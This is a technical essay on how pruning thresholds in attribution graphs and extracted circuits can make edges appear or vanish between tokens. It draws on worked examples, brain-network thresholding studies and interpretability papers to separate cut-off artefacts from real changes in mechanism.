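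For a given pair of unpruned graphs, N and E|Δs| are fixed, and the researcher controls only the cut-off τ. The number of crossings therefore depends on how densely the scores cluster near τ.

Most edges in an attribution graph have very little weight. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) pruned each graph under several settings and looked for the edges that every setting kept. In one analysis, a core of 625 edges accounted for 78% of the total absolute edge weight, and reaching 96% took another 35,725 edges. The core edges therefore averaged 0.12% of the total weight each, about 250 times the average of the additional edges (about 0.0005%). With a grid of 25 settings, edges that survived all of them had about 70 times the average influence of edges that survived only one.

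*DifFRACT* found a similar pattern in an image generator. Its default pruning removed about nine in ten edges but increased the relative error in the graph's total attribution by only about 4 percentage points. Many edges must each have had very little weight.

A cumulative cut-off set at a high share, such as the 98% commonly used for edges, reaches far into this tail. Suppose the number of edges with a score above s is proportional to 1/s, so that if one score cut-off keeps 600 edges, another 60 times lower keeps 36,000. If scores change on average by 0.1% of the higher cut-off, whether the scores are large or small, the formula predicts fewer than one crossing at the higher cut-off and about 2,160 at the lower one.

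The result is less extreme if weak edges change by smaller amounts than strong ones. If every score changes by an average of 5% of its own value, the high cut-off produces about 30 crossings and the low one about 1,800. This may be more realistic for attribution graphs, because an edge's weight is an activation multiplied by the strength of the routes that carry it, so a 5% change in the activation changes the weight by 5%. But an edge can also be weak because strong routes with opposite signs nearly cancel, and a small change in one of those routes could then change the edge's weight by a large fraction.

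A lower cut-off can also increase the number of crossings without changing their share of the graph. With proportional changes, there might be 30 crossings out of 600 edges at the high cut-off and 1,800 out of 36,000 at the low one. Both are 5%, and the Jaccard overlap is about 0.95 in each case. The list of changed edges would be 60 times longer at the low cut-off, even though the overlap is the same.

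The share of edges that change can fall as more edges are kept. *BrainATCL* (2025), a study of brain connections over time, plotted the proportion of newly appearing edges for one person under several cut-offs. Low cut-offs gave dense graphs with a small proportion of new edges, because most had appeared before, while high cut-offs gave sparse graphs that changed more from one time to the next. A cut-off low enough to keep nearly every edge reduces the share that changes, but it leaves a graph too large to read.

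*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) suggests that some of the edges with scores crowded near zero are important. It examined a circuit that earlier researchers had worked out by hand, for the task of naming which of two people receives something. Edges from the heads that directly promote or suppress a name tended to have scores clearly to one side of zero. Edges from several other types of head in the circuit, including those that detect repeated names, had scores centred on zero. A low cut-off on the absolute score falls among these edges, so some of the edges that cross it could be parts of a known circuit.

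### An item that vanishes although its score is the same

The crossing condition assumed that τ was the same for both tokens. Under a cumulative rule, only the share p is fixed, so the score an item needs to be kept depends on all the other scores.

Suppose a graph has five nodes whose shares of total influence are 44%, 22%, 12%, 11% and 11% at token t. The node rule of Ameisen and colleagues keeps nodes as long as the running total is at most 80%. The total is 66% after two nodes, 78% after three and 89% after four, so the rule keeps three. At token t+1 the shares are 48%, 22%, 12%, 9% and 9%. The total is 70% after two nodes and 82% after three, so the rule keeps only two. The third node disappears, although its share is 12% at both tokens.

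The rule keeps a node if the nodes ranked below it together hold at least 20% of the total. The two nodes below the third held 22% at token t and 18% at t+1. The third node vanished at t+1 because the two weakest nodes, which the rule removed at both tokens, became weaker.

If the rule instead kept the smallest set that reaches 80%, it would keep four nodes at token t and three at t+1. The third node would survive, and the one to vanish would be a node whose share fell from 0.11 to 0.09. (At token t two nodes are tied at 0.11, and the rule doesn't determine which of them to keep.)

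An edge or node is kept when its score s exceeds the effective cut-off τ, so its status differs between two tokens if the margin s − τ is positive for one and not for the other. A change in either s or τ can cause this. If the scores near the boundary stayed the same and only τ moved, by Δτ, about N · f(τ) · |Δτ| items would change status, where N is the number of items scored and f is the density of their scores. The graph would then only lose items or only gain them. A one-sided change like this is a reason to check the cut-off first, although a real loss of part of the computation could look the same.

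The way ties are broken can change the contents of a graph even when the scores and the cut-off stay the same. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) compared the ten highest-ranked attention heads in a dense and a sparse version of a model. Many heads had equal scores, and the overlap was high when the software broke ties in the same fixed way for both versions. When the researchers chose at random among the tied heads, the overlap fell to about 0.03, although the graphs and scores had not changed. The apparent agreement came largely from the order in which the software listed the heads. The same could happen with any ranking that has many ties at the cut-off.

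### Other indirect routes

Ameisen and colleagues score an edge by multiplying the edge's share of the input to its target node by that node's influence. Both factors can change while the edge's own weight stays the same.

An edge with a weight of 3 supplies 15% of the input to a node whose inputs add up to 20 in absolute value. If the node's influence is 0.40, the edge's score is 0.060, which passes an effective cut-off of 0.05. If another input to the same node then grows by 5, the total becomes 25, the edge's share falls to 12% and its score falls to 0.048, so pruning removes it.

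Because the calculation ignores signs, a growing input reduces the shares of the others by the same amount whether it promotes or suppresses the target. Error nodes also count as inputs. If the transcoder reconstructs the model less well for one token than for another, the error nodes may take a larger share for that token, and edges between features can drop out even though the model processes those features in the same way.

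An edge can also vanish because its target node loses influence. If the node in the example still had a total input of 20 but its influence fell from 0.40 to 0.30, the edge's score would be 0.045, again below the cut-off. This could happen if the model assigned a lower probability to one of the candidate tokens, because the algorithm weights each output node by its probability. A node that supports only one candidate loses a quarter of its influence when that candidate's probability falls from 0.4 to 0.3 and nothing else changes.

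Pruning a node has a larger effect than pruning an edge, because it also removes every edge attached to the node. The median figures for the pruned image-stream graphs of *DifFRACT* imply about 105 edges per node. A node near the cut-off probably has fewer, since its edges are likely to be weak, but if it falls below the cut-off, dozens of edges could still disappear. Because those edges all meet at one node, a reader could easily mistake their joint disappearance for part of the mechanism shutting down, whereas the same number of scattered losses would look more like noise.

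The algorithm renormalises after removing nodes, so removing a node also raises the shares of other edges into the same targets. Some of these edges may rise above the edge cut-off and appear in the graph for the first time. An edge can therefore appear at token t+1 because another node disappeared.

Applying cut-offs to smaller sets of edges limits these effects but doesn't eliminate them. *DifFRACT* applies its cut-offs separately to edges that start in the image stream and edges that start in the text stream, so a stronger image edge can't push a text edge below the edge cut-off. Under the cumulative rule of Tan and colleagues, an edge is compared only with other edges between the same two layers. But they also remove disconnected nodes, so a small decrease in one edge's score can still remove a whole group of nodes if that edge was the group's last connection to the output.

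### When one removal changes the next

A greedy search such as ACDC creates another way for a small change to make an edge appear or vanish. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) points out that ACDC tests each edge in the circuit left by earlier removals, so a small difference early in the search can change the scores of edges it tests later.

Suppose that edges a and b do much the same job, and that the search tests a first and removes an edge if doing so raises the KL divergence by less than τ = 0.05. At token t, removing a raises the divergence by 0.049, so the search removes it. The model now depends on b, and removing b would raise the divergence by 0.30, so the search keeps b. At token t+1, removing a would raise the divergence by 0.051, so the search keeps a. With a in place, removing b raises the divergence by only 0.01, so the search removes b. The two circuits contain different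 edges, although the only initial difference was a 0.002 increase in the effect of removing a.

Some evidence suggests that an edge's effect depends partly on what else is present. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) tested four circuits, each with less than 4% of the model's edges, by removing each edge once from the full model and once from the circuit. Edges that mattered in the model also mattered in the circuit, but some edges that had no effect in the full model had a small effect in the circuit, probably because the circuit lacked backup components that would have compensated. This suggests that the strongest edges are fairly safe from being pruned by mistake, and that the order of removal matters most for edges with substitutes.

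Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for separate sets of edges that could each perform the name task with all other edges switched off. Two of the sets, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both got every example right but shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard overlap of 4.1%. The search was designed to find such pairs, because it penalised reusing edges. The result shows that a search could arrive at a very different set of edges without losing accuracy, but not that a small change in scores would send an ordinary search from one set to the other.

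### What a crossing leaves open

An edge's disappearance is not always an artefact of the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.10, an edge disappears whether its score falls from 0.30 to zero or from 0.11 to 0.09. The two cases look the same in the pruned graphs, but the scores before pruning distinguish them. Some of the large falls will come from features that really did switch off.

A small change in score doesn't rule out a switch either. Suppose edges 3 and 4 in the six-edge example belong to one route through the model, and edges 5 and 6 to another. The first route's share falls from 22% to 18% and the second's rises from 18% to 22%. These weights alone don't show whether the mechanism switched. Most obviously, both routes may contribute to both tokens, with a slight shift in their balance. But if removing the second route had no effect on the output at token t and changed the answer at t+1,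 it would be reasonable to say that the mechanism had switched.

An edge can even switch from promoting its target to suppressing it without crossing the cut-off. If its score is +0.11 at one token and −0.11 at the next, a cut-off on the absolute value that keeps the edge at the first token also keeps it at the second.

The expected count has a similar limitation because it uses the average change in score. An average of 0.001 could mean that every edge moved by 0.001 or that one edge in a thousand moved by 1, and the formula is meant for the first case. If a researcher finds about as many crossings as the formula predicts, small shifts are enough to explain the number of changed edges, but a few of those edges could still have moved by a large amount.

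Research on SHAP, a different explanation method that scores how much each input feature contributed to a model's prediction, shows why it is risky to attribute every change to the boundary. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared repeated runs on the same inputs with randomised baselines. On a credit-risk dataset, the distance between the full sets of scores exceeded its baseline for almost no pairs of runs, but the difference between the top three features exceeded its baseline for 10–65% of pairs, depending on the model and the sampling method.

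Swaps between third and fourth place account for some of the differences. But with one of the models, the feature in first place also differed in 32% of pairs under one sampling method and 43% under another, which those swaps can't explain. Under the first method, the trained model was the same in every run, so a change in the leading feature wasn't evidence of a new mechanism. When several features have similar scores, small fluctuations can change which one ranks first.

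## What brain-network research found about thresholded graphs

Neuroscientists had to decide which connections count as edges long before attribution graphs existed. In a typical study, researchers use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to track activity across a person's brain for several minutes. They divide the brain into regions, which serve as nodes, and take the correlation between two regions' activity over time as the strength of their connection. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp, can be used similarly. Every pair of regions has some correlation, so most studies apply a cut-off, and many then treat all the remaining edges as equally strong. Masuda, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Introduction to correlation networks*, say this is probably the most common way to turn correlations into a network, but warn that it has several problems.

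Researchers have not agreed on a cut-off. In *The (in)stability of functional brain network measures across thresholds*, Garrison, Scheinost and colleagues (2015) found published correlation cut-offs ranging from 0.1 to 0.8. Other studies fixed the density, the share of possible edges that a graph keeps, at values from 5% to 40%.

### Fixed strength or fixed density

A fixed-strength rule keeps every correlation above a set value, such as 0.3. A fixed-density rule keeps the same percentage of edges in every graph, such as the strongest 15%. Neuroscientists call the second rule proportional thresholding, but it is a top-k rule, not a cumulative cut-off.

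Van Wijk, Stam and Daffertshofer (2010), in *Comparing Brain Networks of Different Size and Connectivity Density Using Graph Theory*, explain why both a fixed strength cut-off and a fixed density can distort comparisons between networks. Suppose patients have weaker correlations overall than healthy people. With a fixed strength cut-off, their graphs will have fewer edges. That alone changes the usual network measures, such as path length (the average number of edges on the shortest route between two nodes) and clustering (how often two neighbours of a node are also connected to each other), even if both groups' brains are organised in the same way. A fixed density equalises the number of edges, but the researcher then has to include correlations that may be noise in weakly connected brains, and can exclude connections that matter in strongly connected ones.

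*Proportional thresholding in resting-state fMRI functional connectivity networks* (van den Heuvel, de Lange and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the trade-off with two toy networks, one with edge strengths of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 and the other with 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. A fixed cut-off of 0.3 keeps four edges in the first network and two in the second. Keeping the strongest half of the edges leaves 0.9 and 0.8 in both, so a fixed density does no harm here. But keeping the top three quarters adds an edge of 0.5 to the first network and one of only 0.2 to the second.

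### Differences that the choice created or reversed

Van den Heuvel and colleagues compared fMRI networks from 48 people with schizophrenia and 44 healthy controls, keeping the strongest 15% of edges in each. The patients' networks had significantly higher global efficiency, meaning shorter routes between regions on average (p = 0.028). Researchers commonly read higher efficiency as a sign of a more random network. But the patients' correlations were also 4.8% weaker overall. When the team removed the four patients with the weakest correlations and the four controls with the strongest, the difference in efficiency disappeared (p = 0.43). The difference remained when they removed eight people at random, so the smaller sample did not explain why it had disappeared.

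Illness could still have changed both the strength and the organisation of the patients' networks. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison in 466 healthy people. The networks of the 100 people with the weakest correlations had higher efficiency and lower clustering than those of the 100 with the strongest, the same pattern that had distinguished patients from controls.

Van den Heuvel and colleagues also compared two parts of the same scan, which is the closest parallel to comparing successive tokens. They cut each healthy person's scan of about 15 minutes in half and built a network from each half. The half with weaker correlations had higher efficiency and lower clustering. They found a similar relationship when they moved a window of 100 time points along the scan. A researcher who tracked only the pruned networks could have mistaken a change in the overall strength of the correlations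 for the brain reorganising itself within minutes.

Their explanation is that weak correlations are noisier, and that noise adds random shortcuts to the network. The direct evidence is modest. In people with weaker correlations overall, the weakest edges that survived pruning were less likely to appear in other people's networks, but the correlation between these two measures was only 0.16. The data also can't rule out that the brain really becomes less clustered when its correlations weaken.

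A simulation avoids that uncertainty because the researcher knows what changed. Hallquist and Hillary (2018), in *Graph theory approaches to functional network organization in brain disorders*, used one person's correlations between 264 brain regions to simulate 50 patients and 50 controls, and repeated this 100 times. In the patients, they raised the correlations of three random regions by 0.14 on average and lowered those of three others by 0.04, a drop that was not significant on average when they compared the full weights. They then counted each region's edges.

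At a fixed density, the three slightly weakened regions appeared to have lost a highly significant number of edges (average t = −6.52). At a fixed strength, the loss was not significant (average t = −1.75). The fixed-density graphs all had the same total number of edges, so each edge that the strengthened regions gained displaced another. Edges just above the cut-off were the easiest to displace. Hallquist and Hillary call this the "whack-a-node" problem. Regions that they had not altered showed no significant change, so the fixed-density rule exaggerated a small drop rather than creating a false one.

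The problem returned when Hallquist and Hillary used a fixed strength cut-off and then made the obvious correction, adjusting statistically for each person's density. The weakened regions again showed a large loss (average t = −6.59) because the adjustment, like a fixed density, forces gains and losses to balance across the network.

A fixed correlation cut-off can reverse a difference between groups as well as exaggerate it. Garrison and colleagues scanned 50 men and 50 women and tried every cut-off from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Women had the longer path length at some cut-offs, and men did at others. A likely reason is that removing edges first lengthens the routes through a network and then breaks it into pieces. The standard calculation leaves out disconnected nodes, so path length falls again once the network starts to fragment. A group with weaker correlations would have longer paths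 at low cut-offs, but its networks would fragment sooner and have shorter paths at high ones.

Under a fixed density, men had the longer path length wherever the difference was significant. The two rules could also give opposite results: after removing the brain-wide average signal, a common processing step, Garrison and colleagues found that global efficiency was higher in men under a fixed strength cut-off but higher in women under a fixed density.

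They concluded that fixed densities give more stable results. This seems to conflict with Hallquist and Hillary's advice to avoid fixed densities when comparing individual nodes, but a stable result can still be wrong. In the schizophrenia data, for example, the effect of overall strength appeared at almost every density between 1% and 35%.

Fixing the density does not always give stable results either. In *The thresholding problem and variability in the EEG graph network parameters*, Adamovich, Zakharov and colleagues (2022) computed networks from EEG recordings at 99 densities. With one way of measuring connections, men scored higher than women on an index of small-world structure (high clustering combined with short paths) when the graphs kept many edges, but the difference reversed when the graphs kept few. In other cases, two neighbouring cut-offs led to different conclusions. The study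 tested 40 combinations of data and network measure at each density, so chance probably accounts for some of the isolated significant results.

### Structure that comes from the cut-off

Pruning can also produce patterns that look like organisation when the underlying data have very little. Cantwell, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Thresholding normally distributed data creates complex networks*, gave every pair of nodes i and j a strength

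X_ij = √(1 − 2ρ) · Y_ij + √ρ · (Z_i + Z_j)

and kept an edge wherever X_ij was at least t. Y_ij is random noise for that pair, Z_i and Z_j are random values belonging to the two nodes, and all of them come from the same normal distribution. The parameter ρ, between 0 and ½, sets how strongly two edges are correlated if they share a node. No node is special by design.

The pruned networks still had short paths, far more triangles than a random graph with the same number of edges, and a few nodes with very many edges. The model could roughly match how edges were distributed among nodes in real networks of school friendships, scientific co-authors and interacting proteins. But it did not produce communities, and its clustering shrank towards zero as the networks grew. A cut-off can therefore account for apparent hubs more easily than for tightly connected groups.

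The model doesn't apply directly to correlations, which must satisfy extra mathematical constraints. But its main assumption, that edges sharing a node also share a component, holds in attribution graphs, where all the edges that leave a feature at one position depend on the same activation. A strongly active feature can look like a hub because its activation lifts many of its edges over an absolute cut-off. If that activation falls slightly, several of those edges can disappear at once. In Ameisen and colleagues' edge scores, edges into the same target node also share a component, that node's influence. Several edges disappearing around one node are therefore not independent evidence of a switch.

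### Remedies and their costs

The most common precaution is to repeat the analysis at several cut-offs. Of the 106 clinical studies that Hallquist and Hillary reviewed, 29% used a range of densities and 26% a range of strengths. Repeating the analysis can reveal a result that depends on one arbitrary value, but it can't remove a bias that is present at every cut-off. For example, *Functional Organization of the Action Observation Network in Autism* found shorter paths and higher efficiency in the control group at all 39 correlation cut-offs it tried. The controls' graphs were also denser at all 39, so the agreement between cut-offs did not show that the networks were organised differently. The study's comparison at fixed density was more informative, and there the difference in path length had the same direction, at least at low densities.

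To avoid choosing one density, some researchers plot a network measure against density and use the area under the curve as a single number. Van den Heuvel and colleagues found that this made their problem worse. Healthy people with weak and strong correlations still differed, and a smaller gap in overall strength was enough to produce a significant result. The area can also hide a reversal, because a positive difference at low densities can cancel a negative one at high densities. Adamovich and colleagues note that such methods work best when the effect changes steadily in one direction.

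Another option is to choose one set of edges for everybody. *A transdiagnostic data-driven study of children's behaviour and the functional connectome* selected the strongest 25% of edges at the group level and kept those edges in every child's network, with each child's own weights. The cut-off therefore can't make an edge present in one child's network and absent from another's. However, a connection that is strong in only a few children may be missing from all the networks.

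Weighted measures keep the strength of each connection instead of recording only whether it is present. In Hallquist and Hillary's simulation, weighted measures detected the regions with a large change without exaggerating the small one. But overall strength can still affect the results. Van den Heuvel and colleagues still found a weaker version of their artefact, and van Wijk and colleagues point out that differences in weights influence network measures much as differences in density do. Simpson, Bowman and Laurienti (2013) report in *Analyzing complex functional brain networks* that the calculations were feasible for networks of up to about 1,000 nodes, but not for the most detailed brain networks, which have about 20,000.

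Another group of methods, based on percolation, uses the network's own structure to set the cut-off. These methods remove edges from weakest to strongest and stop just before the network splits into disconnected parts. The procedure is slow, and *A Percolation-based Thresholding Method with Applications in Functional Connectivity Analysis* (2017) warns that it may not suit very large networks. The cut-off for the whole graph could also depend on a single weak edge, if that edge is the only one connecting two parts.

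In *Cluster-Span Threshold*, Smith, Azami and colleagues (2016) propose a cut-off based on clustering. It is the density at which two nodes that share a neighbour are themselves connected in half of all cases. They tested it on EEG recordings from about 20 people who had to memorise either shapes alone or shapes with colours. With ordinary cut-offs, clustering differed significantly between the tasks at densities of 30% and 40% but not at 20%, while path length differed only at 20%. At the clustering-based cut-off, both path length and density differed. But the method makes clustering the same in every network, so researchers can no longer use clustering to compare networks. There is also no strong reason to think a half is the right value for a brain network, let alone for an attribution graph, whose edges all run forwards towards an output.

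Persistent homology records how a graph changes across all cut-offs instead of relying on one. It adds edges from strongest to weakest and records the scores at which separate groups of nodes join and loops close. Fuller versions also record when loops fill in. Small changes in edge scores cause only small changes in this record. If no edge score changes by more than δ, the recorded scores shift by at most δ, though structures that last over only a small range of scores may appear or disappear.

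A drawback of persistent homology is that its record doesn't identify the edges. Suppose four nodes form a ring, with scores of 0.50 for P–Q, 0.30 for Q–R, 0.11 for R–S and 0.09 for S–P. At the next token, the last two scores swap. A cut-off of 0.10 would show one edge lost and another gained. Persistent homology gives the same record both times, with groups joining at 0.50, 0.30 and 0.11 and a loop closing at 0.09. That is useful here, but the before and after records would also match if R–S and S–P had swapped scores of 0.40 and 0.01, which could be a real change of route. The basic method also ignores the direction of edges. It is better suited to comparing the overall shapes of graphs, and Hallquist and Hillary mention work that used it to compare brain networks across different ways of dividing the brain into regions.

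Any summary of a whole network can miss a local change. In a second simulation, Hallquist and Hillary strengthened different large groups of regions in patients and controls. The number of edges within those groups differed greatly between patients and controls, but an index of small-world structure did not differ significantly at any density they tried.

### What carries over to attribution graphs

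Sampling noise affects the correlations in brain networks but not the edge weights in attribution graphs. A correlation is estimated from a limited number of measurements, so another scan would give a different value. An attribution edge is calculated exactly for one input, so repeating the calculation gives the same weight, apart from rounding. A weak edge may still be unimportant, and the transcoder may still misrepresent the model.

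In brain data, a fall in overall strength can change which edges are kept even at a fixed density, because the noise doesn't shrink with the signal and can reorder the weak edges. An attribution graph has no such noise, so a uniform change in strength doesn't affect which edges a top-k or cumulative rule keeps, though it can affect which edges pass an absolute cut-off.

Changes in attribution graphs are rarely uniform, however, and the whack-a-node problem can arise without noise. Under a top-k rule, a feature that gains edges must displace other edges. The normalisation that Ameisen and colleagues use has a similar effect among the inputs to each node, so edges that appear to fade as others grow may not have weakened. Comparing the weights before normalisation would show whether they had, as long as the tool saved them.

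Density effects also occur in attribution graphs, where they are harder to control. Most brain studies use the same regions for everybody, so fixing the number of edges also fixes the density. Two pruned attribution graphs usually contain different numbers of nodes, so they can differ in density even when they have the same number of edges. Before claiming that the model used longer paths or more hubs for one token than for another, researchers therefore need to check that the difference doesn't just result from the graphs' sizes.

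## How much extracted circuits change with the cut-off

The overlap of 0.33 in the six-edge example came from invented scores. Parekh's CIRCUS experiments pruned real attribution graphs, each under several settings. The model, prompt, target token and unpruned graph stayed the same across settings, so any difference between the pruned versions of a graph comes from the cut-offs alone.

### One graph under many settings

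The experiments used two small open models, Gemma-2-2B with 50 prompts and Llama-3.2-1B with 20. The prompts asked for short factual completions, such as capitals, sums and trivia. Each setting combined a cumulative cut-off for nodes with one for edges. If E_b is the set of edges that setting b keeps, and B is the number of settings, the stability score of an edge e is

s(e) = (1/B) · Σ_b 1[e ∈ E_b]

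An edge's score is the fraction of settings that keep it, so an edge kept by six of nine settings scores 0.67. Edges kept by every setting score 1 and form the consensus circuit, or core. Parekh labels an edge "contingent" if at least half of the settings, but not all, keep it, and treats edges kept by fewer than half as noise. The scores depend on which settings are chosen.

Across nine settings, two pruned versions of the same graph had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.33 in Gemma and 0.35 in Llama. If two graphs have the same number of edges, an overlap of a third means they share half their edges.

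The consensus is only informative if the settings are not nested. Suppose each setting keeps everything that the stricter ones keep, plus some more. The edges common to all the graphs are then simply the edges of the strictest one. Parekh's nested list started at 0.6 for nodes and 0.95 for edges, went through the usual 0.8 and 0.98, and ended at 0.9 and 0.99. The consensus matched a single setting on all 50 Gemma prompts. (The paper's results section calls this the "loosest" setting, but it must be the strictest, as the method section correctly explains.)

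Parekh moved the two cut-offs in opposite directions to avoid nested graphs. A setting of 0.6 for nodes and 0.99 for edges keeps few nodes but nearly all the edges between them, while 0.9 for nodes and 0.95 for edges keeps many nodes but only their stronger edges, so neither graph contains the other. The consensus of nine such settings matched a single setting on only 8 of the 50 Gemma prompts and none of the 20 Llama prompts.

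Still, this consensus is less new than it looks from those counts. If both cut-offs were fixed scores, the edges that survived both of these settings would be exactly those left by applying the strict node cut-off and the strict edge cut-off together. With cumulative cut-offs, the two sets can differ, but only because removing nodes changes the scores and their total.

The nested list shows more clearly how fast a graph grows. Its strictest graph, the 625-edge core mentioned earlier, made up 2.5% of the loosest graph. Another 73% of the loosest graph's edges appeared in no other graph. These figures imply that the usual setting kept about 6,800 edges and the loosest about 25,000. The strictest and usual graphs therefore overlap by only 0.09, even though the first lies entirely inside the second. The 2.5% is specific to the strictest and loosest settings, so it isn't a general estimate of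 how many edges are robust.

The size of the core also depends on the list of settings. A different set of three left 887 edges in the core, and a grid of 25 settings left between 180 and 265 (a 95% interval). But even the smallest of these cores held 72–74% of the total absolute edge weight.

Parekh then tested whether the core affects the model's output. For 20 prompts, Parekh replaced the activations of the core's nodes with those from a prompt that had a different answer, and measured how far the logits moved towards that answer. The average shift was 19.4, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random nodes and 1.6 for nodes chosen to have similar influence. The core's shift was 57% of the 34.2 produced by replacing every node that any setting had kept. Its advantage over the influence-matched nodes is statistically significant, although the paper gives two different p-values for it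 (0.0004 and 0.0026). Oddly, the influence-matched nodes did worse than random ones. The test is also better evidence about nodes than about edges. In an approximate test of single edges, the rank correlation between an edge's stability and the effect of removing it was only 0.29.

The figures for total weight also need some caution. Under nine settings, the core (the edges common to all nine graphs) held 81% of the weight in Gemma, yet it failed to beat a random draw of equally many edges on 13 of 50 prompts. If the nine graphs overlap by a third on average, the core can make up at most about a third of their union, so a random draw of that size should hold no more than about a third of the weight. The comparison may have used another measure, but the figures as reported are inconsistent.

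### A baseline for comparing two tokens

Changing only the cut-offs can produce two pruned graphs for the same token that overlap by 0.35. An overlap of 0.35 between the pruned graphs for tokens t and t+1 is therefore not enough to show a large change of mechanism. To interpret it, we need to compare it with the overlap between two cut-off settings on one token.

Other researchers cannot simply use 0.33 as a baseline, because Parekh chose the settings to differ from each other, whereas someone comparing two tokens would normally use one setting for both. CIRCUS also explained only one token per prompt, using short factual prompts and models with one or two billion parameters, so the value may be different for longer answers.

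A fairer comparison would be between token t's graph and the same graph at a neighbouring setting, for example with an edge cut-off of 0.975 instead of 0.98. This shows how many scores lie close to the cut-off. The number of edges that cross depends on the same density f(τ) whether the cut-off moves or the scores drift, so a graph that is sensitive to the cut-off will also be sensitive to drift.

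If the graphs for tokens s and t overlap by 0.40, and token t's graphs at two neighbouring cut-offs overlap by 0.45, then scores clustered near the cut-off could explain most of the difference between the tokens. That explanation is much less likely if token t's two graphs overlap by 0.95.

Graphs of different sizes are harder to compare, because their Jaccard overlap can't exceed the size of the smaller graph divided by the size of the larger one. A graph with 5,000 edges and another with 10,000 can overlap by at most 0.50. Researchers should report this maximum next to the measured overlap.

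### Changing the data and the method

Cut-offs are only one source of instability. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, extracted 330 circuits from GPT-2 small for one task, which was to give a valid end year for a war. They varied the sample of prompts, the method of scoring edges, the way of combining scores across prompts, the type of intervention and the pruning. Of the model's 32,491 edges, 464 appeared in at least one circuit. About half of those appeared in at least 10% of the circuits, and 94 in at least 30%. According to a figure caption, seven edges appeared in more than 80%, but the accompanying table lists four above 80% and seven above 70%.

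Nearly 99% of the edges therefore appeared in none of the circuits, and the circuits differed on most of the rest. Even the most common edge, from the MLP block in layer 10 to the output, was missing from 8.5% of the circuits. Because the choices varied together, the result doesn't show how much of the difference came from pruning.

Another experiment by Méloux and colleagues is closer to the problem of small changes in scores. They kept the method and settings fixed, drew 100 new samples of prompts (with replacement) from the same dataset, and extracted a circuit from each. The average overlap between circuits was 0.56 across models and tasks, but it varied widely. In GPT-2 small, all circuits for subject–verb agreement were identical, while those for naming which of two people receives something overlapped by 0.67. In Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap on the naming task was only 0.39.

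In GPT-2 small, an edge's exact effect typically varied between prompts by about half its average size, and a common gradient-based estimate varied by more than its average. Selecting edges by score turns some of that variation into edges that appear or vanish. Some of the GPT-2 small results fell into separate clusters of overlap values. The clusters could mean that several distinct circuits perform the task, but Méloux and colleagues say that a few borderline edges might also explain them.

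Circuits with little in common can also reproduce the model's answers about equally well. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B, six of seven variants of the method gave circuits that disagreed with the full model on 19–20% of the year prompts. One of these was the median circuit, and the other five had overlaps of 0.09 to 0.57 with it. The circuits had only 10 to 28 edges, so replacing a few edges changed the overlap substantially.

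Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across resampled data is at least 0.8. That threshold doesn't apply to comparisons between two tokens. An attribution graph explains a single prompt, so there is no data to resample, and the circuits for two tokens may overlap by less than 0.8 simply because the model is producing different words.

### Chance overlap and loss limits

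High overlaps can also mislead. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* studied transformers trained to choose the next step in simple logical proofs. In the tie-breaking comparison described earlier, breaking ties in a fixed order gave an attention-head overlap of 0.67 on one set of examples and 0.55 on another. A separate analysis scored individual weights and added up the scores for each head, which left no ties at tenth place. Its overlap was 0.006, close to the 0.005 expected by chance.

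The researchers also extracted circuits twice from the same sparse model and compared the ten strongest groups of connections. The overlap was about 0.8, only slightly above the 0.75–0.77 for random draws from the same candidates. With so few candidates, any two selections of ten will share most of their members. The order of the groups was a better sign of repeatability, since it agreed far more closely than random orders would.

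The same study varied τ, a limit on the loss. Its procedure ranked the parts of a model and kept the smallest tested number that held the loss under τ. As τ rose from 0.04 to 0.20, the average circuit shrank from 36% of the available nodes to 24%. The study also compared circuit sizes across models with different early training. At a limit of 0.04, models that had trained on a mixture of single-rule and multi-rule proofs had the largest circuits, but at 0.08 and every higher limit, models that had started with only single-rule proofs did.

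A researcher who had tried only one limit could have reported either ranking, depending on which one they chose. But only 30% of the circuits met the limit of 0.04, compared with 63% at 0.08 and 76% at 0.20. When no circuit met the limit, the procedure selected the one with the lowest loss. The reversal may therefore come partly from circuits that didn't meet the limit.

### A different pruning test for the same prediction

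The test a pruned graph must pass can matter more than the numerical cut-off. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a four-layer language model into simple pieces called subcomponents and built attribution graphs with them as nodes. They used one graph to explain why the model continues "The princess lost" with "her", which it predicts with a probability of 0.586.

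To prune this graph, they searched for a small set of subcomponents that preserved the prediction when the rest were weakened or removed. The table shows how the result depended on what the search did to the rest. An adversarial removal is one that an algorithm selects to do as much damage to the prediction as possible.

| Treatment of the other subcomponents during pruning | Subcomponents kept | Probability of "her" with the others removed | Probability of "her" under adversarial removal |
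|---|---|---|---|
| Removed completely | 6 | 0.895 | Below 0.0005 |
| Removed by random amounts | 14 | Not reported | Below 0.0005 |
| Removed by random and by adversarial amounts | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents correspond almost exactly to the strongest parts of two paths in the larger graph. One path carries the information that a princess is female, and the other detects the verb "lost". The small graph shows those paths correctly but leaves out subcomponents that suppress competing predictions. If someone used one test for token t and another for token t+1, most of the graph might seem to appear or vanish between the two tokens.

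Even with the same test, a difference in settings can be mistaken for a difference in computation. When Bushnaq and colleagues changed "princess" to "prince", the graph for "his" had 160 subcomponents, 95 of which matched the princess graph at the same positions, a Jaccard overlap of 0.44. But the search used a graph-size penalty of 0.09 for "princess" and 0.05 for "prince", which may explain some of the difference.

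They also explained two positions in one prompt, which is closer to a comparison between successive tokens. The prompt opens an angle bracket and lists the letters u and v. The model gives a closing bracket a probability of 0.547 after v and 0.119 after u. The two graphs had similar structures and almost the same number of subcomponents, 158 for v and 162 for u. The penalties also seem to have differed here, with 0.05 for v and 0.1 for u. A higher penalty produces a smaller graph, so with equal penalties the graph for u would probably have been noticeably larger than the graph for v.

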